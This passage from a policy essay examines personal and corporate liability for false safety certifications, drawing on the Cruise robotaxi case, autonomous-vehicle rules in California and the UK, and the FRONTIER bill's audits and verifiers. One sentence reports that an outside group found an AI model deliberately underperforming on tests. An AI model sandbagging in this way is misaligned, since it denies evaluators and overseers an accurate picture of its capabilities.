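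Regulators later penalized Cruise. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reports that the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, settled allegations of a cover-up for $112,500. *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024) reports NHTSA's penalty.

| Authority | Date | Sanction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California DMV | October 2023 | Suspension of driverless permits |
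| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million |
| Federal prosecutors | November 2024 | $500,000 and a three-year agreement |

The fines total about $2.1 million. Press reports put Cruise's settlement with the injured woman at $8 million to $12 million. The suspension probably hurt Cruise more than either, because it stopped the company from earning money from driverless rides. In December 2024, less than a month after the criminal settlement, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the cost of expanding the business.

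Prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record to influence a federal investigation, an offence that carries up to 20 years in prison for an individual. Under the deferred prosecution agreement, Cruise admitted the charge and promised to cooperate with investigators, set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. Prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the agreement. The $500,000 fine was the usual maximum for a company.

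Prosecutors said they agreed to these terms partly because Cruise had investigated itself, published the findings and shared some legally privileged documents. They also gave Cruise credit for making sure the employees it had identified as responsible no longer worked there.

Several senior people had left by then. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, resigned in November 2023, and his co-founder Daniel Kan followed a day later. In December Cruise dismissed nine executives, including its chief operating officer and its chief legal officer. These departures do not show that everyone who left had a part in the false report, and prosecutors have not announced charges against any individual.

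A case against an individual at Cruise would have been difficult. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that the evidence did not show that employees had set out to mislead regulators. It blamed failings including poor leadership, bad judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators. Ten months later Cruise admitted to a crime that requires intent. Like Boeing, it accepted a charge that prosecutors might not have been able to prove against any individual.

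### What California requires for a driverless permit

A manufacturer needs a deployment permit from the DMV before it can sell driverless cars or rides in them to the public in California. The DMV proposed new permit rules in April 2025, revised them twice and adopted them on April 28, 2026.

The rules, in California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), require the manufacturer to certify a long list of statements. These include:

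- it has tested the cars for at least 50,000 miles in autonomous mode on public roads (500,000 miles with a driver and 500,000 without for heavy trucks)
- the cars cannot drive themselves outside the conditions the manufacturer designed them for
- the cars record at least 30 seconds of sensor data before a collision
- it has tested the cars and "is satisfied, based on the results", that they are safe for public roads.

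The mileage certification resembles sentence (A), since an investigator can check it against records. The last certification is closer to sentence (C), "the model poses no unreasonable catastrophic risk", but it is safer to sign because the manufacturer certifies that it is satisfied, and a later crash does not make that false. Under the reasoning in *Omnicare*, the statement would be false if the manufacturer privately had serious doubts, and it could be misleading if it had skipped an important test.

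CalChamber's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* lists almost the same wording for this certification in the earlier rules, under which Cruise got its permit. Cruise must therefore have told the state that it was satisfied its cars were safe. But the authorities penalised it for what it said about one crash, which was much easier to disprove than the certification.

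#### Who signs

The rules require the "party completing the plan or report" to sign it under penalty of perjury and certify that its contents are correct. They do not require a signature from the chief executive or any other named officer. An older rule in the California Code of Regulations, *Identification of Autonomous Test Vehicles*, did require a signature from someone with authority to bind the manufacturer.

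SB 1047 would have required a senior executive to sign the company's safety statement. The driverless car rules require a signature from someone closer to the work, who is likely to know whether the report is correct. If an AI law copied those rules, the head of evaluations might sign the test report while the CTO signed nothing. The head of evaluations would have more reason than the CTO to check each item, but might not have the power to delay the release. He would also risk a perjury charge if his superiors pressed him into signing a false report.

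#### What changed in 2026

The main addition is a compulsory safety case. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a draft of the companion rules, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the driving system does not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. Previously, a manufacturer had to give the DMV such a safety assessment only if it had already published one.

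The DMV will evaluate the safety case and may ask outside experts for help. It can grant a permit only if it is satisfied that the system poses no unreasonable risk. As in aviation, the company supplies the evidence and the regulator makes the final judgement. Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) points out that the rules do not define "unreasonable risk", so the DMV has wide discretion. The law firm also reports that the California Teamsters, a union, have vowed to challenge the rules in court.

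The 2026 rules also make it easier for the DMV to act on false information. The DMV could already suspend a permit immediately if a manufacturer misrepresented safety information. It can now also suspend or revoke a permit, usually after 30 days' notice, if the manufacturer submitted "incorrect or misleading information" in its application or any other filing. The manufacturer need not have known the information was wrong, and there is no good-faith exception.

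Suspension can be too drastic a response to a minor error, as grounding a widely used airliner would be. The DMV can now choose a smaller sanction, such as limiting the number of cars, their hours or the weather in which they drive. An AI regulator with similar powers could limit who may use a model until the developer repeats an outdated test.

The rules do less about outdated tests themselves. A manufacturer must apply again before it makes any of seven changes, such as adding a new area or raising the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. Installing a new version of the driving software requires another application only if it leads to one of those changes. A manufacturer could therefore replace the software it tested without applying for a new permit, the same weakness that the twelfth test exposes.

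### The UK's offences and the nominated individual

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* covers England, Wales and Scotland. It allows the government to authorise a self-driving vehicle if a company takes general responsibility for how the vehicle drives. The Act calls this company the "authorised self-driving entity".

Under section 24, the company commits an offence if it gives the government information that is false or misleading in a way relevant to safety, or if it fails to provide safety information the law requires. Information is relevant if it would affect a reasonable observer's view of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. This test is close to the reasonable-reader test that US courts might adopt for AI transparency reports.

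Prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone knew the information was false. The company has a due diligence defence if it can show that it took every reasonable precaution and exercised proper care to prevent the offence. Cruise would probably have failed this test, because its employees had a video of the dragging and the company still left the dragging out of two reports.

#### When someone dies or is seriously injured

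Section 25 creates a more serious offence, with a maximum of 14 years in prison compared with five under section 24. It applies if accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone.

Cruise's false report would not have made the company guilty of the heavier offence for the woman's injuries, because Cruise filed it after the crash. But if another Cruise car had later failed to detect a person underneath it and dragged them, the company could have been guilty. It would have had a defence if the false report no longer significantly affected the risk by then, for example because the company had corrected the report and fixed the software. This gives companies a strong reason to correct mistakes, an incentive that SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly lack.

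#### The person who answers for the information

The Act lets the government require the company to nominate an individual, with that individual's consent, to be responsible for the information the company provides. If the company commits an offence under section 24, the nominated individual is also guilty of it unless she can prove that she exercised due diligence to prevent it.

| Who | What prosecutors must prove | Main defence | Maximum sentence |
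| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company | It gave false or misleading safety information, or withheld required information | Due diligence by the company | Unlimited fine |
| Nominated individual | The company did so, and she was responsible for that information | Due diligence by her | 5 years |
| Senior manager | The company committed the offence, and she consented to it or connived in it | Due diligence by the company | 5 years |
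| Anyone who destroys, hides or alters the information | She intended to keep accurate information from the government | None in section 24 | 5 years |

The 14-year maximum also appears to apply to all three kinds of individual, because section 25 covers any "person" who has committed the basic offence.

Suppose the CTO were the nominated individual for information about testing. She saw twelve ticks in a summary table, asked no questions and let the report go out. She did not know that the twelfth test was outdated, so she would not be guilty of any of the US false-statement crimes. Under the UK rule she would probably be guilty, because someone who only glances at a summary table has not taken all reasonable care. If she had compared a sample of the ticks with the test logs, and the test manager had forged those logs, she would have a good defence.

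The nominated individual is in one respect worse off than John Park, because she has to prove her own diligence. Once Park produced some evidence that he was powerless, the government would have had to prove that he was not. Parliament abandoned a similar burden for senior bankers because it considered the burden unfair, even though they faced only regulatory penalties and she could go to prison. UK courts sometimes require the accused only to produce some evidence under such clauses, and they may do the same here.

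The court must also ignore the company's due-diligence defence when it decides whether the nominated individual is guilty, so she could in theory be convicted even if the company is acquitted.

The government can also require a particular employee to answer questions, and refusing without a reasonable excuse is an offence. Prosecutors generally cannot use the answers against her, but they can if they charge her with giving false safety information or withholding safety information. In the US, the CTO could refuse to answer if a truthful answer might help convict her.

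#### Why name one person

The offences originated in a January 2022 joint report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform. The commissions reasoned that safety regulation depends on candour from developers, who know far more than the regulator about how their systems behave.

Naming an individual gives that person a personal reason to ensure that candour. In the CTO's company, the engineer knew about the old test, but a colleague in another department drafted the filing. A nominated individual would have good reason to bring the two together before the report went out. She could also resist pressure from an impatient chief executive by saying that she would not risk prison to meet the launch date.

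However, the Act does not specify how senior the named individual must be. A company could nominate a compliance manager who has no control over testing, and pay her well for the risk. The government could prevent this by requiring in its regulations that the individual have the authority to stop a filing.

As of June 2026, none of the part of the Act that contains these offences was in force. Ministers must get Parliament's approval for a statement of safety principles before they can authorise any vehicle, and they still have to decide whether to require nominated individuals. The government's *Call for Evidence Developing AV Regulatory Framework* says that the Vehicle Certification Agency will handle approvals and authorisations. The government has said it aims to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

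### The federal bills in the United States

US federal law does not require a safety case for a driverless car. For nearly a decade, NHTSA has encouraged manufacturers to submit voluntary self-assessments, but according to Covington, manufacturers have tended to send high-level descriptions of their products.

The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, which Representative Bob Latta of Ohio introduced in the U.S. House in February, would ban the sale of an automated driving system unless its manufacturer had developed a safety case. The safety case would have to support the manufacturer's conclusion that the system "will not present an unreasonable risk" of accidents, death or injury. NHTSA would have until September 30, 2027, to make this a federal safety standard that applies to each version of a driving system. Covering each version would deal with software changes better than California's list of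 seven.

As introduced, the bill's safety-case section does not require an officer's signature. It would let NHTSA set procedures for manufacturers "to certify the completion of a safety case" and to hand it over on request. A certificate of completion is close to sentence (A), because it shows that the manufacturer did the work but not that the work was good. NHTSA might never read the safety case, whereas California's DMV must evaluate one before granting a permit.

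Existing law could make the certificate slightly more demanding. Manufacturers already certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no one may issue such a certificate if, using reasonable care, they would have reason to know it was false or misleading in a material respect. If the safety case became part of a standard, a manufacturer that carelessly certified an incomplete safety case could face civil penalties.

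The bill's prospects are uncertain. A House panel advanced it by 12 votes to 11 on February 10 (Briceno, *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*, 2026). In May the full committee sent a broader bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, to the House (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House*, 2026). A different committee and agency oversee driverless trucks (Holland & Knight, 2026), and the Knott amendment's offence of using a fraudulent certification concerns that agency's rules. In mid-November, campaigners were still urging Democrats to reject the wider transportation bill (Wilson, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*, 2026). Like the FRONTIER Act, these bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before the session ends in January.

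Supporters of the SELF DRIVE Act want national standards to replace state restrictions. If the final law prevented California from requiring its own permits, the state would lose the power it used against Cruise three weeks after the crash. The criminal case ended more than a year later, with a $500,000 fine.

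## When an outside auditor or verifier signs

AI developers write their own safety statements under the laws now in force, just as Cruise wrote the false report about its own crash. Illinois will require an outside auditor's signature from 2028, and the federal FRONTIER bill would require signatures from two kinds of outsider. These outsiders might catch a false statement that the company's own staff missed or hid, but if they don't, the developer still bears most of the legal risk.

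### The Illinois audit

The Illinois frontier AI law, signed on July 6, is the first in the US to require independent audits of developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Under the Illinois General Assembly text, a developer with more than $500 million in revenue must hire a third party every year. The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer "substantially complied", with any material deviations and the reasons for them
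- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has put senior people in charge and given them real power
- the auditor's methods, the information reviewed, the people involved and their conflicts of interest
- the lead auditor's signature "certifying the results of the audit".

The audit covers section 10 of the law, which requires developers to follow their frameworks, publish transparency reports and send summaries of internal-use risks to the state. Section 10 also bans false or misleading safety statements, so the auditor has to consider whether claims like (A), "the tests in our framework were run before release", are true. The audit does not cover incident reporting, which comes under a different section.

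The auditor does not have to decide whether a model is safe. If a framework requires two easy tests and the developer runs both, the auditor can truthfully report full compliance.

The auditor has a right to all the materials she reasonably needs, so she could compare the test logs with the released model and discover that the twelfth test ran on an older version. But she might not consider one outdated test a material deviation. The audit is also annual, so she might find the problem months after the release.

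The independence rules are fairly basic. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor and can replace her the next year. It can also require her to read documents on its premises and forbid her to take notes. She must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for accountants but mostly not for evaluators of frontier models.

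A developer that skips the audit can face the same civil penalties as one that makes a false safety statement. The law sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report, because its ban on false statements applies only to developers. But the law does not protect auditors from lawsuits, so they are still subject to ordinary fraud and negligence law.

### The two outside checks in the FRONTIER bill

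The first check in the U.S. House of Representatives text closely resembles the Illinois audit, though it covers only whether a developer followed its own framework. The second, more ambitious check would require the largest developers to also retain an independent verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimates that about five companies would fall into this group.

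This verifier would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards are adequate. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, compares the audit to checking that a student's essay answers the question, and the verifier's work to judging the essay's arguments. The verifier's judgement is close to sentence (C), "the model poses no unreasonable catastrophic risk". One version of SB 1047 would have required an officer to swear to something similar, whereas the FRONTIER bill would have the outside verifier make the judgement.

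| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER audit | FRONTIER verification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers covered | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Main question | Did the developer comply with section 10? | Did it follow its own framework? | Are its safeguards adequate? |
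| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Who gets the report first | The developer | The developer | The developer and the Commerce Department together |
| Government licence | No | No | Yes |
| Immunity from lawsuits | None | None | Nearly complete for catastrophes |

After each verification report, the developer has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will fix any problems. The verifier then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those fixes are adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the department its own account, including that opinion.

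The verifier must also file a supplemental report within seven days if new information invalidates an earlier finding or shows that the developer's account to the department is no longer accurate. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The verifier's lead assessor signs each regular report. She certifies that it "is accurate and does not omit any material information", that the verifier was qualified and free of conflicts, and that the assessment followed the regulations. Unlike a Sarbanes-Oxley certification, hers is not limited to what she knows, so read literally, it would be wrong if the developer had hidden an important test result from her. However, the bill prohibits only misrepresentations and omissions that the verifier makes "knowingly", so an honest mistake would not violate it.

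The bill's financial penalties for false reports apply only to developers. A verifier that lies could lose its licence. Its lead assessor could also be prosecuted under the general false-statement law, because the verifier's report goes to a federal department.

### The verifier's immunity

A licensed verifier would be immune from all claims for losses from a catastrophe involving a model it assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by the verifier's wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

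The FRONTIER bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a 2005 law that protects companies supplying vaccines and drugs in public health emergencies. Under that law, recklessness is not enough. A victim must show that the defendant acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew there was no legal or factual justification, and disregarded a risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit. The bill adds that a verifier that followed its legal obligations cannot have committed wilful misconduct. The victim also cannot demand the verifier's internal documents until a court has had the chance to dismiss the case.

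The exception does not cover property damage. Suppose a verifier knowingly omits a failed cybersecurity test from its report, and the model later disables a power company's network, causing $2 billion in damage but no injuries. The power company could not sue the verifier. If it sued the developer instead, the developer apparently could not make the verifier pay a share of the damages.

The lead assessor's own immunity is less clear. The immunity provision mentions the verification organization but not its employees, whereas the 2005 law expressly protects employees too. A court might still extend the immunity to her.

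IAPP's *A View from DC* describes the June discussion draft as giving verifiers a liability shield, and the idea has been in the proposal since then. The bill's official summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), does not mention the shield.

### Would a market work without it?

The main argument for immunity is that few organisations would take the job without it. Airia, a software company, wrote that the immunity in the June draft would encourage third parties to enter the market. Suppose a verifier earns $20 million a year from one developer and has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of owing $10 billion for a catastrophe. Its expected liability is $10 million a year, half its fee, and insurers might refuse to cover that risk. Careful verifiers might also avoid the riskiest developers, which need careful assessment the most.

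The argument against it is that a careless verifier would have little to lose. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that the developer would typically choose and pay the verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to be lenient. King expects competition to reward good work, because no developer wants a verifier known for being "slow or incompetent". But a developer in a hurry to release a model may consider a thorough verifier slow. The market has about five customers, so a verifier that loses one loses a fifth of its potential clients.

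Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, emphasises that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable. Revocation would be a serious penalty, but the government might hesitate to close a verifier if only two or three existed.

Insurers or governments could also do the checks. LawAI proposes mandatory liability insurance, so that insurers would have their own money at stake when they assess risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on another proposal, suggests that with roughly five frontier developers, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent. A government assessor would have no customers to please, but it would need enough money and staff to keep up with releases.

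ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* warns that the private market for verifiers would take years to develop, while the bill would override state laws immediately. The Illinois law is one of those the bill names. The federal compliance audit would partly fill the gap, since it would start within about a year. But nobody would have to assess whether the frameworks were adequate until a year after the first verifier with capacity received its licence.

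### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. An estimated 400,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, had certified PIP's quality system since 1997. Under EU rules, device manufacturers choose and pay a government-approved private certifier, much like the arrangement in the FRONTIER bill.

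PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from TÜV's inspectors, who announced their visits in advance. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, and PIP went into liquidation. A court later sentenced Mas to four years in prison. Because PIP could not compensate the women, many of them sued its certifier.

One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, sought €40,000 in Germany. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise inspections, test the devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. But a certifier with evidence that a device might not meet the rules had to take all the steps necessary to do its job. The court left each country to decide when patients could claim compensation. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim.

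French courts disagreed about TÜV's liability. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, an appeals court reversed that decision in 2015, and France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018. In May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent in a case involving about 2,700 women. Claimants argued that PIP's purchase records would have exposed the fraud, because PIP was buying far too little approved gel for the number of implants it made.

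This history weakens the argument for immunity, because a catastrophe could bankrupt an AI developer just as the scandal bankrupted PIP. Victims would then have no solvent defendant to sue unless the verifier had acted wilfully, a standard that TÜV's negligence would not have met.

The case does not show that liability makes certifiers careful. TÜV missed the fraud even though it could have been sued throughout. But the law was so unclear that the threat of a lawsuit may have had little effect on its inspections.

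The worry about the supply of certifiers has some support. The EU adopted stricter rules in 2017, including surprise inspections at least once every five years, and in 2023 it postponed its deadlines because too few certifiers had qualified. But stricter entry requirements seem to have caused most of this shortage, and immunity from lawsuits would not have fixed it.

TÜV's failure also shows the danger of checking a company's procedures without checking its product. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that verifiers should examine the AI models themselves, with their own tools. The FRONTIER bill would give verifiers access to a developer's systems, but it largely lets the verifier and the department choose the methods.

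### Financial auditors after Enron

Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, earned $52 million from the company in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. The $52 million was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, yet the firm approved misleading accounts. An AI verifier could depend on one client for most of its income, which might make objecting even harder.

In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing an investigation by destroying documents. Its clients left and the firm collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. The market punished Andersen, as King's argument predicts, but only after investors had lost billions. The collapse also hurt thousands of employees who had never worked on Enron.

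The Sarbanes-Oxley Act banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, required lead partners to rotate after five years, and made independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms. In its 2024 inspections, the board found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions in 39% of the audits it reviewed, down from 46% a year earlier. The board doesn't choose all the audits it reviews at random, and a poor audit does not mean the accounts were wrong. Even so, licensing a verifier without regularly checking its work seems risky.

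The FRONTIER bill lets the Commerce Department order a repeat assessment and requires a yearly government report on verifiers' independence. It does not require verifiers to rotate staff, nor does it require the department to inspect them regularly, though regulations could add both requirements.

Financial auditors have no immunity like the one in the bill, but courts limit who can sue them for negligence. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue an auditor for ordinary negligence, citing the danger of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". California's Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992). Federal securities law is stricter about public share offerings. If the audited accounts in the offering documents are wrong, the auditor can be liable to investors unless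 it proves it investigated reasonably.

The audit market has survived under these rules, although four firms dominate it. The comparison with AI is imperfect because accounting standards are better developed, and investors cannot lose more than they invested. But it suggests that lawmakers could limit verifiers' liability without reducing it to almost nothing. In Germany, for example, the auditor of a listed company owes its client at most €16 million for ordinary negligence. Germany removed the cap for gross negligence after the payments company Wirecard collapsed.

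A similar cap, combined with mandatory insurance, would address the danger that one verdict could destroy a verifier. The bill's immunity goes much further, since it protects even a verifier that lies, as long as nobody dies or suffers a serious physical injury.

### Whether an officer can rely on a clean audit

A clean audit can help the CTO show that she believed her statement and had good reason to, but it does not automatically excuse a false statement. Courts usually ask whether the officer gave the expert all the important facts, received an opinion on the question at issue, and relied on it honestly and reasonably.

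Suppose the CTO certifies (B), "we complied with our framework", after an auditor with full access to the test logs reported no deviations. If the auditor missed the twelfth test, she has a strong defence to any crime that requires knowledge. The company could also argue that its statement was reasonable under the good-faith exception, although the engineer's ticket would still count against it.

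If the CTO knew about the problem, the clean audit would not help her. In *United States v. Erickson* (1979), a federal appeals court held that an accountant's approval does not establish the good faith of an officer who knows the accounts are false. This is true even if she told the auditor everything and the auditor wrongly approved the statement, though her openness might help show that she honestly misunderstood the rules.

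The defence is weakest if she withheld information. If she told her staff to show the auditor the twelve ticks but not the logs, the auditor would only be repeating the company's mistake. Her instruction would also be evidence that she suspected a problem. At WorldCom, a telecommunications company that collapsed in 2002, managers refused to let Andersen see parts of the accounting records. Andersen approved the accounts anyway, but a jury convicted WorldCom's chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, of fraud in 2005.

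If an engineer hid the logs without the CTO's knowledge, the CTO could still have relied on the audit in good faith. It would be harder for the company to claim the same, because its own employee had caused the auditor's mistake.

Securities rules specifically prohibit officers and directors from misleading their company's auditor. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER bill contain no such rule for officers. The bill would let the government penalise one of the largest developers up to $1 million a day for denying a verifier access, and would require the verifier to report any material limits on its access. An officer who gave the verifier forged logs could also be prosecuted for causing a false statement to the Commerce Department, even if she never wrote to the department herself.

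An audit also covers only certain questions and a certain period. An Illinois audit of compliance in 2028 would not justify a claim about a model released in 2029, and it would give little support to sentence (C) for any model. Cooley warns that critical findings may become evidence against the company in enforcement cases and lawsuits. An officer who repeats a safety claim after an auditor has questioned it will struggle to defend that claim as reasonable.

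Some legislators have tried to give outside certification more legal weight. According to LawAI, a failed California bill, SB 813, would have shielded developers from tort liability if they met standards set by an accredited private organisation. Connecticut has authorised a pilot in which certification would help a company in court but would not fully protect it.

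## Whether officers should certify AI safety personally

An outside auditor can check a developer's safety statement but has little control over how the company prepares it. An officer does have that control, and supporters of personal certification want to give her a strong reason to use it. Their argument depends on four claims:

1. The company knows more about its models than the regulator does.
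2. Penalties on the company alone are too small, or shareholders end up paying them.
3. An officer who must sign personally will ask more questions before she does.
4. She can find out whether the statement is true.

The first two claims are mostly right. There is little evidence for the third, and the fourth depends on what she has to sign on the form.

### What the company knows

California trusts developers to design their own safety practices partly because developers have much of the relevant expertise, as Singer and colleagues note in *Trust but Verify*. Developers also have the test logs. An engineer at the CTO's company recorded that the twelfth test ran on an older version of the model, and the attorney general's office could not have learned this from the published report.

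But the CTO did not know it either. Supporters can reply that requiring her signature is meant to fix this, because it gives her a reason to check more than the summary table.

A harder objection to answer is that sometimes nobody at the company knows. Brookings points out that finding everything a large language model can do is difficult, and that developers are still working out how to test for it. An outside group, Apollo Research, found that GPT-5.3-Codex deliberately underperformed on some tests. Requiring a signature may bring out what the staff know, but it cannot give them knowledge that nobody has.

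### Penalties on the company alone

Delaying a release by a week to run a safety test can cost even a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold more than the $1 million maximum fine for a first false statement. If the state has a one-in-ten chance of winning a case, the expected fine is at most $100,000, so the company saves money by skipping the test. An officer is unlikely to accept a one-in-ten chance of prison for the same saving. The parliamentary commission behind the UK's senior managers regime made a similar point about banks, warning that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere".

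An alternative to personal certification is to raise the fines on companies. The EU can already fine developers up to 3% of their turnover. Shareholders, who would bear the fines, are partly responsible because they profit from an early release and choose the directors. Founders own large stakes in many private AI companies, so a large fine would cost them a lot too.

But a company cannot pay a fine larger than its assets, and the fine may come years after the responsible officer has left with her bonus. Supporters are therefore right that company fines leave a gap, though it is less clear that criminal certification fills it. Brookings notes that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and convict even more rarely, because intent is hard to prove, and companies or insurers often cover an officer's other costs. The penalties she is most likely to pay herself are the repayment of a bonus, as under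 section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and personal fines like those in the UK regime, neither of which requires her to have certified anything.

### Whether signing makes people check

Nobody has tested whether a technology executive who must certify a safety report checks it more carefully. The available evidence comes from studies of share prices, auditors and British banks, and from experiments on honesty.

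#### Share prices after the 2002 certifications

In June 2002, shortly before Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley, the SEC ordered the chief executives and chief financial officers of 947 large companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate, or to explain under oath why they could not. If investors had doubted a company's accounts, its share price should have risen when its executives swore to them.

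Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem looked for this effect at the 688 companies that faced an August 14 deadline. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* reports that certification was a "non-event". Share prices did not react significantly when executives certified, or when the few who could not certify missed the deadline. The companies that missed it were already bankrupt or had well-known accounting problems. Haslem told Florida State University (2007) that the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad".

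Other researchers disagree. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) examined the same order and found that the shares of certifying companies rose on average by more than market movements would explain.

Hirtle (2003), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, studied 40 large banking companies, all of which certified their financial statements. On the day a bank certified, its shares rose 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points more than expected, which was not statistically significant. But banks that had not yet certified also gained on July 31, when the first two banks certified, perhaps because investors guessed that the rest would follow. Across the two days combined, the average gain was 0.85% to 1%, or $85 million to $100 million for a bank worth $10 billion. The gain was larger at banks with assets that outsiders find hard to value, such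 as business loans.

Much of this result depends on a single day, and something else could have raised large banks' share prices on July 31. Hirtle's best evidence against this is that the next 25 largest banks, which the order did not cover, showed no significant gain. Analysts' earnings forecasts for the certifying banks also moved closer together over the following year, compared with forecasts for the other 25.

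If Hirtle is right, certification is most informative when outsiders can't easily see inside a company, and frontier AI developers fit that description well. But all these studies measure what investors learned, and an executive could have reassured investors without checking anything new.

*Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) comes a little closer to measuring conduct, finding that companies whose executives certified voluntarily were less likely to inflate their earnings. But honest companies may simply have been more likely to volunteer, in which case requiring certification would not make other companies honest.

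#### Experiments on signatures and oaths

In 2012 five researchers reported that people are more honest if they sign a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, than if they sign at the bottom. They had run two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 people, and a field experiment with 13,488 car insurance records. Governments spent time and money applying the idea.

*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reported six studies with 5,794 people and found no effect. The last study, with 1,235 people, repeated an experiment from the 2012 paper that had reported an effect. All five of the original researchers co-wrote the new paper. It also reported that drivers in the two groups of the original insurance experiment had started with very different mileages, about 75,000 and 60,000, which should not happen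 if the groups are random. In 2021 Data Colada, a blog that checks behavioural research, published evidence of fraud in the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper.

The failure is a reason for legislators not to expect much from moving the signature line. It is weaker evidence on whether to require a signature at all, because most of the studies compared one signature position with another. One of the six also included people who signed nothing, and they reported about the same results as those who signed.

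The wording may matter more. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025) tested 21 oaths in an online game in which 21,506 people in the UK and US could earn more by evading tax. Ten oaths raised compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. Experts could not predict which would work best, so a regulator should probably test its certification wording before adopting it.

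These players knew the truth and were tempted to lie about it. The CTO with the twelve ticks believes a false statement and needs a reason to doubt it. An oath that makes people more honest would not necessarily lead her to check it.

#### Auditors who sign in their own names

Audit partners are a closer comparison, since each signs for a team's work. Some countries have required the partner in charge to sign the audit report personally, instead of only in the firm's name.

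According to *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality*, a 2013 study by Carcello and Li found that audits improved after the UK required audit partners to sign their reports personally. The study found improvements such as fewer unexplained accounting adjustments and fewer companies only narrowly meeting earnings targets. But *Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner signature mandate* (2014) found no substantial change under such a rule, and calculated that its tests would probably have detected an effect large enough to matter. *Engagement partner identification format and audit quality* (2023) calls the overall evidence mixed.

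A US rule that took effect in 2017 requires audit firms to name the partner in charge of an audit, but on a form separate from the audit report. CFO Dive describes a study that found no improvement in audit quality. The researchers suggested that partners may already have felt accountable, or that a name on a separate form was too easy to overlook. If the second explanation is right, the officer who certifies an AI system's safety should be named on the safety report itself.

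#### The UK senior managers regime

The UK regime offers some evidence on whether personal responsibility changes behaviour, though it does not require managers to certify reports. The PRA surveyed a sample of 140 firms for its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) and received about 120 replies. Of the senior managers who answered, 94% thought the regime had changed behaviour for the better, and 96% of the firms agreed.

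The PRA advises caution about these figures because regulated firms were answering their own regulator. Reid adds in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the survey covered less than 10% of the firms under the regime. Mondaq reports that the industry's trade association also surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 banks and concluded that banks had become more cautious about risk.

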